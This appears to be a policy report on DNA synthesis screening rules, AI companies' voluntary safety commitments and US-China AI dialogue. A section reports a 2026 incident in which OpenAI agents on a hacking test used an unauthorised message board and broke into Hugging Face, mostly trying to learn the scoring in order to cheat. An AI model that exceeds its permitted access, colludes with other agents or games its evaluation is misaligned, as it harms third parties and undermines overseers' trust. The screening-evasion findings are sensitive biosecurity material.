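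The government's guidance also influenced the consortium, which rewrote its protocol in 2017 to help members follow it. The new version limited sales of regulated sequences to "bona fide" laboratories. The government used the same term in its 2023 revision, which also covered RNA, shorter sequences and the makers of benchtop machines that print DNA inside a laboratory. In 2022, California passed a law requiring one of its public university systems to write rules for buying synthetic genes and to consider the consortium's criteria in doing so.

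The 2024 framework tied federal life sciences funding to these practices. Recipients would have to buy from providers that declared they met the framework's requirements, though nobody would verify the declarations. The first stage was due to start on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They missed that deadline by 15 months. In the meantime, Epstein and colleagues heard from researchers who disagreed about whether the 2023 guidance still applied.

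The replacement policy came on 5 November 2026. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set screening standards, test the screening services and keep the list of dangerous sequences. Federally funded researchers will have to buy from suppliers on a public list, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Those suppliers must keep records for at least eight years, matching the consortium's figure, up from three years in the 2024 framework. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

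| Text | Force | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US guidance, 2010 | Voluntary | Replaced in 2023 |
| US guidance, 2023 | Voluntary | New policy will supersede parts of it |
| US framework, 2024 | Condition of federal research funding | Replaced in November 2026 |
| US executive order, May 2025 | Binds federal agencies, not companies | Led to the November 2026 policy |
| US national policy, November 2026 | Condition of federal research funding | Phasing in, with full force in October 2027 |
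| UK guidance, October 2024 | Voluntary | Published, with no enforcement |
| ISO 20688-2, 2024 | Voluntary technical standard | Published; no country has to adopt it |
| EU Biotech Act, proposed December 2025 | Would be law | Under consideration, with adoption expected in 2027 |

Seventeen years after the consortium's first protocol, none of these texts yet requires every seller in a country to screen. The EU proposal would require screening by anyone who makes or sells synthetic DNA in the Union. Member states would audit providers, and fines could reach 5 percent of a company's annual global revenue, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026). Two bills in the US Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would extend screening beyond federally funded buyers. A similar bill in New Zealand has stalled in a wider dispute over genetically modified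 organisms.

The new American policy could also change quickly. A later administration can revise it without Congress, and NIST is required to do its part only if it has the funding.

### How reliably do companies screen?

In the best-known test of the industry's screening, Edison, Toner and Esvelt reported in 2024 on orders to 38 providers for DNA related to the 1918 influenza virus, which US law controls. Thirty-six of the providers supplied material that the researchers thought screening should have stopped. Consortium membership made almost no difference, since 12 of the 13 members in the test supplied the material, as did 24 of the 25 non-members.

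The consortium called the study misleading, saying that the companies knew the orders were connected with prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and that its members had checked sequences and customers correctly. But Zakaria and colleagues describe the customer as a fictitious organisation with no laboratory. If the consortium is right, the result reflects companies' trust in a famous university more than the quality of their software. The researchers also chose a difficult kind of order, so their figures do not show how often companies would miss a straightforward one.

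Interviews give a more favourable picture, which is to be expected when companies describe their own work. Kane and Parker interviewed 18 companies for a 2024 survey, summarised by Epstein and colleagues, and found that they treated every order as potentially dangerous until it passed checks. But the companies' methods varied in sensitivity, as did their ways of monitoring their own performance, which Kane and Parker blamed on the lack of standardised oversight.

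In October 2025 a team that included Microsoft and two DNA manufacturers showed that some screening tools could miss proteins redesigned with AI. The team helped develop a patch, and in a second test the tools missed 3 percent of the dangerous sequences. Industry and researchers found and largely repaired the weakness without waiting for a government, although Zakaria and colleagues report that later tests still found differences between tools.

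Sentinel Bio, which funds work on preventing pandemics, wants more than 80 percent of providers to screen orders and customers by 2030. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) adds a target that 90 percent of providers correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. The nearest available figures are about 10 percent for visible screening and 5 percent for the 2024 test, though neither measures exactly what the targets do.

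### The company that does not check

Screening became relatively more expensive as DNA became cheaper, because the cost of experts' time did not fall with the price of DNA. To illustrate with invented numbers, checks that cost an average of $20 per order add 2 percent to a $1,000 order, but 20 percent if the price of the same DNA falls to $100.

A DNA synthesis company that skips screening can charge less, deliver sooner and ask customers fewer questions. One that refuses a suspicious order loses the sale, and the customer may still get the DNA from a competitor. Screening does keep the careful company out of a scandal, but a disaster caused by another company's product would damage its market too. A satellite operator that avoids collisions, by contrast, protects its own satellites even if other operators are careless.

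Some providers have never had much reason to start screening orders. Researchers in 15 African countries told interviewers that the companies they bought from did little or no screening, largely because few of those countries have clear rules. Free software has lowered the cost of starting. SecureDNA, a project that began at MIT, compares orders with its database while both are encrypted, which protects customers' designs and stops anyone from extracting a list of dangerous sequences. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) offers another free tool and is based in Switzerland so that the tool doesn't appear to belong to any one country's system.

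Companies that use free screening tools still have to pay experts to follow up matches, so governments have tried to make screening a condition of getting business. American customers buy 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA, and foreign companies also want their business, so Mehta and Hopkins think American requirements could plausibly reduce risk from about half of global orders. That estimate depends on rules for the whole market, which Congress has not passed. The November policy does not cover private buyers, so a supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. An estimated 25 percent of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* (2026).

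Many companies that already screen now want the law to make their competitors do it too. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June 2026 calling for mandatory screening. Large manufacturers could also gain commercially, because they can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones. Mehta and Hopkins warn against rules that entrench large manufacturers.

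Some scientists doubt that screening reduces the danger much. They argue that building a working pathogen takes practical skill as well as synthetic DNA, and that institutions already supervise most of the laboratories involved. Epstein and colleagues favour caution because they expect more people to acquire those skills and think AI may make this even easier.

### What a rival government learns

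American and Chinese DNA manufacturers follow the same screening protocol without an agreement between their governments, a political divide that the satellite operators' code did not cross. The Chinese companies BGI and Tsingke Biotech belong to the consortium and declare that they screen, although China has no national guidance on the subject. Each government therefore has some reason to think that a terrorist would find it harder to buy dangerous DNA from the other country's largest suppliers. A government could also cite its companies' screening as partial evidence that it takes seriously its duty under the BWC to prevent biological weapons work on its territory.

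It would struggle to prove the point to a sceptic. Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030 include "strategic ambiguity", which means publishing little enough that criminals cannot tell which providers might let an order through. That is a sensible way to deter criminals, but it leaves foreign governments equally uncertain.

Reports of suspicious orders also go to national authorities rather than to a body shared by rival countries. Under the new American policy, approved screening services will report flagged orders directly to agencies such as the FBI. A Chinese manufacturer that wanted federally funded American customers would have to use one of those services, and Beijing may not welcome that. Mehta and Hopkins note that mistrust already discourages the two countries from exchanging information about suspicious customers, even though a buyer refused in one country can try the other.

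Screening reveals almost nothing about whether a state has a weapons programme. A government can make DNA in its own laboratories without ordering from a supplier. If it buys from a company, a genuine government laboratory is a legitimate customer for regulated sequences under the protocol, and the company does not track the DNA after delivery. Under the 2001 text, inspectors would have carried out random visits and investigations at places where weapons work might happen.

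## What have AI companies promised one another and the public, and have they kept to it?

OpenAI, one of the leading AI companies, openly discussed how to reassure rival governments, which DNA manufacturers were not trying to do when they wrote their screening protocol. In 2023 OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, a research group at the University of California, held a workshop for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Participants discussed how AI models might lead states into conflict and which confidence-building measures could help prevent it. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) published the results that August in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: Workshop Proceedings*.

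Participants proposed six measures, which either companies or governments could carry out. AI companies have made three main sets of promises that partly overlap with these measures. They made the first to the White House, starting in 2023, the second to one another through their industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, and the third to the public at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

### Six measures from a workshop

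A crisis hotline would let one government ask another whether a person or an AI system was behind an alarming act. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after its crew trusted a weapon system that had wrongly identified the plane as a military aircraft. An outsider could easily have taken the mistake for a deliberate attack. But a hotline works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 the Chinese military refused a call from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States.

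Incident sharing would work more like accident reporting in aviation. Companies would report failures, near misses and newly discovered dangerous abilities to a body they trusted, which could remove identifying details and pass on the lessons. The participants could not settle what counts as an incident or what would motivate a company to report one accurately. They thought a body like the computer emergency response teams in cybersecurity might coordinate the reporting.

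A system card is a developer's description of what a model is for, where it fails and how it behaved when testers tried to make it do harm. Readers don't need access to the model, so a company can publish a card without revealing how to copy its work. Without that access, though, readers often can't check the card, and Shoker and colleagues point out that a rival might exaggerate or understate what its models can do.

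Content provenance means recording where a picture, video or text came from. A cryptographic record can show which model produced an image and how someone edited it later. A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself. Either might help a government assess something like the fake video of March 2022, in which Ukraine's president appeared to tell his soldiers to surrender. But ordinary image compression removes some watermarks, and a forger can add one to a genuine picture to discredit it.

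In joint red-teaming, companies or countries would attack a model together to find out what harmful things it can do. One precedent is Locked Shields, a NATO centre's yearly cyber exercise, which drew more than 2,000 specialists from 32 countries in 2022. Rivals could also hold a table-top exercise as a Track 2 dialogue, talking through an invented crisis to learn how the others would respond.

Companies could share datasets of dangerous requests that a model should refuse, along with tests of whether it does. Small developers would benefit most, because they cannot afford to hire many experts. But American export rules restrict what companies can tell foreigners about weapons, and refusals cover only dangers that somebody has already identified.

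| Measure | Position in 2026 | Who runs it | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | None of the three sets of company promises includes one | Governments run the existing military hotlines | The governments on the line |
| Incident sharing | In use since 2025 | Frontier Model Forum | Its member companies |
| System cards | Standard at the leading developers | Each developer | Anyone |
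| Provenance and watermarks | In use, but unevenly | Developers, with standards from an industry coalition | Anyone with a tool that reads the mark |
| Joint red-teaming and table-top exercises | Outsiders test some models; the promises do not cover table-top exercises | Developers, with the testers they invite | The developer, and the public if the developer publishes |
| Sharing datasets and evaluations | Partly in use | Frontier Model Forum, and companies that publish their tests | Forum members, or anyone if published |

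Companies have done the most on measures that also help them sell or protect their products. Customers read system cards, and a company that hears about an attack on a competitor's model can defend its own. Companies have done less to set up direct lines to foreign governments, which have no such commercial use.

### Eight promises to the White House

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first promises in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. The eight promises fell into three groups. They took effect immediately and were to last until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

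- On safety, companies would have insiders and outsiders test their models for serious risks, and would share information about dangers with other companies and governments.
- On security, they would protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and encourage outsiders to report flaws.
- On public trust, they would mark AI-generated content, report what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

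The July version applied only to models more powerful than any already released, including OpenAI's GPT-4. A company could therefore have launched a model about as good as GPT-4 without having to keep any of the promises. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signing company's own best.

The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House included no way to check whether the companies kept them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, therefore turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions based on their wording. They answered each question for all 16 companies using material the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, though Apple had signed only five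 months before the cut-off.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scoring zero. That average works out to eight of the 48 points available across three questions, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all eight between them. Some of the zeros are unfair, because companies that mostly use other people's models have few weights to protect, but that doesn't excuse Meta, which builds its own.

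A zero in this audit means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept a commitment, which doesn't prove that the company broke it. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and publishing details of security measures could help thieves. Wang and colleagues argue that most companies could disclose more without harming their security or their business. They also acknowledge a larger limitation, that nobody knows what the companies would have done without the promises. Researchers could compare members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with non-members, but the audit has no such comparison group.

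### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

The six highest scorers in the audit were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. This does not show that the Forum made them more careful, because they are also large companies with staff to write public documents, and all six had signed the White House promises in the first round. The Forum still had the same six members in June 2026, when its director, Chris Meserole, listed them in congressional testimony (Meserole 2026, written version).

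The Forum began in July 2023 with a mandate to build secure ways of sharing information about AI risks among companies, governments and others. It then spent about a year working out with its members' experts and lawyers what competitors could safely tell one another. All the members signed an agreement in March 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It covers three kinds of information:

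1. Weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards.
2. Threats, such as the methods and identities of people trying to break into or manipulate models.
3. Abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting without human control.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information of all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks, and had used the arrangement to develop tests for requests that could serve either research or weapons work. The Forum gave no figures for how much they had shared and did not describe any harm they had prevented. It keeps the exchanges confidential to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law, so outsiders must rely on its own account of whether the system works.

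The Forum distinguishes this sharing from incident reporting, in which a company tells an authority within a set time what went wrong. Members may brief a government about a new danger, but the Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes these briefings as voluntary and often informal. It planned to try sharing with other frontier AI companies next and to add channels to governments as needed.

The Forum may even reduce a rival government's confidence. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used it to share information about Chinese attempts to copy their models, according to *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, a business-advice article citing Bloomberg. The companies were entitled to protect their products, but an official in Beijing would see six American companies pooling intelligence, partly about Chinese competitors, in a channel that no Chinese company can read.

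### What companies signed in Seoul

The Seoul commitments have a wider membership and a harder central promise. The British and South Korean governments announced them on 21 May 2024 with 16 signatories, listed in AGORA's copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories included all seven companies from the first round of White House promises, along with Cohere and IBM from the second. The other seven were xAI, Mistral, Samsung, Naver, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute and China's Zhipu. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia joined later.

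Each company agreed to publish a safety framework, a policy for managing severe risks, before the next summit in France. The framework would set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not do so. According to a note, it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, which is close to the UN space experts' requirement that others be able to confirm a measure.

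The terms also allowed companies to change their approach as the science developed, as long as they announced the changes publicly and gave reasons. Companies could withhold sensitive details from the public if they shared more with "trusted actors" such as their home governments.

The frameworks were due on 10 February 2025. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists them in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which shows that 12 of the 20 signatories published one. IBM only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices. The remaining six, including Mistral, Zhipu and Inflection, had still published nothing by December 2025.

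The Midas Project, a campaign group, applied a stricter test and found that most of the original 16 companies had not met every part of the promise, according to its press release, carried by the Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). It named Mistral, Meta and xAI, although METR counts Meta and xAI as having published. The results differ because METR records whether a document exists, while the Midas Project judged whether the document did what the company had promised.

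METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the 12 documents, supports the stricter view. It records which of them include conditions for halting a model's release and which include conditions for halting its development, both of which the Seoul text required.

| The framework has conditions for halting | Companies |
|---|---|
| Both release and development | Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
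| Release only | Amazon, Naver, xAI |
| Development only | Magic, Nvidia |
| Neither | Cohere |

By December 2025, only six of the 20 signatories had put both halves of the central promise in writing. The commitments have no provision for governments to penalise the other 14. The Paris summit, which was the deadline, also focused more on AI's opportunities than on its dangers, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute thought this left the future of such standards in doubt.

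### Companies that loosened their frameworks

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, reported that four of those six companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or dropped commitments to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, has a panel of experts grade AI companies twice a year.

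According to the panel, Anthropic replaced a promise to pause with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's framework now allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor behaves less carefully. Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta had retreated from its own. One panellist thought Anthropic's change had damaged safety frameworks across the industry, probably because Anthropic had seemed the most committed.

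There is a reasonable case for conditional promises. If one developer stops and the others carry on, the world may be no safer, and the one that stopped loses its influence over what happens next. In the earlier example of ten satellite operators, an operator that was careful alone gave up 4 and gained 1. Many people will not believe a company that promises to accept such a loss indefinitely.

In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, on condition that other leading companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time and on terms that everyone could verify. Neither defined what would trigger a pause or who would decide when to end it. If every company waits for the others, nobody stops, and a conditional promise also depends on knowing what competitors are doing. Neither company can observe the work inside a Chinese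 developer, or much of the work inside the other.

The Seoul text allowed companies to revise their frameworks, so a company that loosens its framework does not necessarily break its promise, but it does if it gives no explanation. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that some commitments appeared to have weakened without a clear justification. They add that without a record of what changed and why, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards.

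A study by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI scored the 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, which means much of the shortfall comes from omitting measures that at least one competitor has already agreed to take.

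These scores measure the frameworks against an ideal, so a company could score badly while keeping every promise it made. The study also covers only what companies wrote down. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing, or would take them "as appropriate", and it was often unclear who had the final say. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may work better as tools for a company's own staff than as a way for outsiders to hold it to account.

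California can now fine a large developer for violating its own framework, which gives companies another reason to word their frameworks loosely.

### Grades from the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on what they do as well as what they promise. For the July 2026 grades, seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, including testing for dangerous abilities and protection for whistleblowers. Each expert could decide which indicators mattered most. The institute then averaged the experts' grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0.

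Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Meta scored 1.32. The Chinese companies Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Alibaba Cloud scored just under 0.9, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Mistral and Z.ai had still not published the frameworks they promised in Seoul, nearly 16 months after the deadline.

The institute also sent each company 35 questions about matters that are hard to research from outside, such as the financial ties between developers and the people who test their models. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had answered before.

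Companies that disagree with the institute have some grounds to complain about their grades, which partly reflect cooperation with the institute and agreement with its outlook. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another is whether the company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The institute also has to assume that companies' official reports are true, because it cannot check them.

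The findings about outside testing depend less on anyone's outlook. The panel found that almost no company had its safety tests independently reviewed. Google DeepMind and OpenAI paid their outside testers, which limits how independent those testers can be. Only OpenAI explained how outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and it disclosed that testers finished after staff had already been using the model widely for some time. A system card published at release may therefore come too late to warn anyone about internal use.

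Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the index as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. The index covers evidence up to 3 June 2026. About a month later, an accident at OpenAI showed how much the public can learn when a company gives outsiders access.

### A break-in and an outside investigation

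In July 2026 many of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were taking a test of their hacking skills, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the break-in that month and then invited METR to investigate how the agents had behaved.

Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of agents at work, including their written reasoning. METR published its findings on 26 August, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. That was 44 days after the end of the week it had mainly studied. OpenAI published a separate report that drew partly on METR's work, but the investigators did not see it in advance.

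The public learned from METR's report that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that 700 of them had joined the attack. The most common motive in their written reasoning was to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, thought OpenAI had set an excellent precedent by sharing the records. METR took no payment for the work.

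However, OpenAI limited the investigation's scope. The investigators could study the agents' behaviour and reasoning, but not whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the damage extended or whether its planned repairs would be enough. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, although OpenAI had said elsewhere that agents had been using such message boards since May and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July. OpenAI could also remove material before publication. In a passage reprinted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise.

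In the comments on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one reader argued that nobody should call the report independent, because METR needs OpenAI's goodwill to investigate the next incident. The same reader wanted companies to give investigators the kind of access that American air-crash investigators have. Others objected that the investigators could not run experiments on the model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI had shut down. Another reader pointed out that OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and twice invited the team back when the data proved inadequate.

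METR's effort was small compared with the nuclear industry's inspections. INPO regularly sends teams of about 20 to every American nuclear site, whether or not anything has gone wrong. METR sent three people for six days, after an accident, because the company asked. But METR published its findings, while INPO keeps its grades secret, so a foreign government could learn more from METR.

METR wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had already documented dozens of other cases across the major AI companies.

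### What a foreign government could use

System cards are the easiest of these practices for a foreign government to use. Officials in Beijing can read an American company's card the day it appears, and if the model is on sale, they may be able to test some of the card's claims themselves. But because the card describes a product, it reveals little about more powerful models the company has not released, or about a version it has adapted for the US military.

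The safety frameworks could reveal more, because a clear threshold would let a foreign government predict when a company would stop, but vague wording and conditions about competitors have removed much of that value. The frameworks deal mainly with terrorists or criminals who misuse a model, and with models that escape human control. Rival governments share an interest in preventing both, as they do in screening DNA orders. METR's list of threats does not include the use of a model by the developer's own government.

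Watermarks mostly help a country's own public tell whether a picture is real. They could help in an international crisis if a state promised to watermark all its AI-generated content and kept that promise. But a state that wanted to deceive would use a model that leaves no watermark, so a missing watermark doesn't prove that content is authentic.

The promise companies made in Seoul to share more with their home governments may even increase suspicion abroad. Washington learns more about what American models can do and Beijing learns more about Chinese ones, which helps with domestic regulation, but each government knows the other is receiving information it will not see. Under the White House promises and the Forum's agreement, companies likewise share details with governments they trust or with other Forum members.

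METR's investigation comes closest to what participants in the 2023 workshop had in mind, because it produced public evidence about why AI agents had attacked someone. If the agents had broken into a Chinese ministry instead of an American company, Beijing would first have asked whether Washington had ordered the attack. A detailed outside report showing that the agents were only trying to cheat on a test might have helped answer that question. But Beijing would have had to wait more than six weeks for the report, and to trust three Americans working under terms set by OpenAI. In the first hours it would have needed someone to call, but a hotline is the only one of the six measures that no company has promised.

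## Do AI companies' practices build confidence between the United States and China?

Confidence-building measures are meant for governments like those of the United States and China, which compete over AI and distrust each other's military plans. Most agreements between AI companies, however, join firms from one country or from friendly ones. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum are American, for example, and no Chinese developer took part in the promises to the White House. American and Chinese companies with no arrangement between them may end up arguing in public, as SpaceX and CAS Space did over the satellite approach of December 2025. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, the one measure that no company had promised.

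### Official talks, with a two-year gap

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at Woodside, California, in November 2023 to open talks on AI. Xi seemed serious about a channel for emergencies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, but people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, blames mismatched delegations. The United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy specialists who wanted American export controls on advanced chips lifted.

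Late in 2024, the two governments agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. In *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, says the Geneva meeting led to that agreement and was the only formal discussion of AI risks between the two governments before 2026. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, Xi raised AI cooperation with Donald Trump in 2025, but the American side did not acknowledge discussing it.

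Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about 18. On 24 September, after Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

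That week Xi made a state visit to Washington, and both governments announced a standing dialogue and the incident channel. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reprints the two announcements. They match almost word for word, except that the White House uses its new name for AI, "super intelligence".

Before the next summit, in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Three days before the summit, the United States tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips. After the summit, Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum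 Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

Bessent described a firmer result, saying the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His spoken summary, given in a television interview, leaves open what counts as "major" or "involved".

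The incident channel also lacks detail. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, public statements still did not cover who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The UN space experts wanted to know who would carry out a measure, when and how. Nobody outside the two governments can yet answer those questions about the incident channel.

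Other dialogues between the two countries have lasted. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend learning from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two armed forces discuss safety at sea. They find that such dialogues survive when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides get something practical from attending. China has not yet made clear what it wants from a dialogue on AI. A commentary published by Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, criticises China for setting out no public agenda, which leaves the Americans to shape much of the list of topics.

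### Meetings between companies, scientists and former officials

In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had met Chinese experts privately in Geneva in July and October 2023, before the two presidents met at Woodside. The experts included researchers from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions. The Shaikh Group, a mediation organisation, arranged the meetings with the knowledge of the American, British and Chinese governments. The big Chinese technology companies did not take part.

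The Geneva participants discussed the dangers of AI and the need for more safety research, but published no joint text. Like other Track 2 dialogues, the meetings may have improved understanding, but they are not known to have led to any routine practice, such as exchanging test results.

Scientists have put more in writing. The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in Britain in October 2023 and bring together researchers such as Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on red lines that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval. In their statement, they warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes" (quoted in christian.r, 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*).

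At another meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, leading Chinese and foreign scientists signed the "Shanghai Consensus", which called for red lines and for research into AI that is safe by design. According to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*, Hinton also discussed AI safety privately with Chinese officials around that time. The scientists therefore have some access to government. But they do not run AI companies, and a company that crossed one of their red lines would not be breaking a commitment it had made.

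Older Track 2 dialogues address governments directly. Tsinghua CISS has worked with the Brookings Institution on AI and security since October 2019, according to its *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Participants in a separate dialogue on the digital economy agreed on recommendations for both governments in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025).

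These unofficial talks probably helped keep the idea of an emergency channel in circulation while officials were not meeting, but it is hard to show that they did more to bring about the official agreements of 2026. In May of that year, Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua CISS, proposed technical exchanges on testing and a way for the two countries to communicate about incidents. She warned that one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. Both proposals were on the official agenda by November. But Xi had already shown interest in an emergency channel in 2023, and specialists in Washington had been recommending one since at least 2024.

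### What Chinese companies have signed

The Seoul commitments are the main set of promises about advanced AI to include companies from both the United States and China. Three Chinese developers, Zhipu (now Z.ai), 01.AI and MiniMax, signed them. In 2025, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese signatories had kept the commitments. Several Western signatories had fallen short too.

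In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, made a larger set of promises at home by signing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. They promised to attack their own models to find severe threats, to be open about what the models can and cannot do, and to set up security teams. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American research institute, noted strong similarities to the wording of the Seoul commitments.

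The AI Industry Alliance of China coordinated Chinese companies' AI safety commitments. A think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), has a leading role in the alliance. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT belongs to the industry ministry and is central to both the companies' safety commitments and the country's AI standards. The commitments are therefore more official than their American counterparts, and a foreign government can read them partly as a sign of what the ministry wants.

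Companies renewed the commitments in July 2025 under the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association, the network that represents China abroad on AI safety. The new version put slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and on the most severe risks. DeepSeek, China's best-known developer at the time, did not sign it. Its absence may mean that companies are free to refuse, which would make the other signatures a little more meaningful. But it also meant that the renewed commitments did not cover the company American officials most wanted to know about. In a later initiative, 13 Chinese companies signed commitments on the safety of AI agents, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

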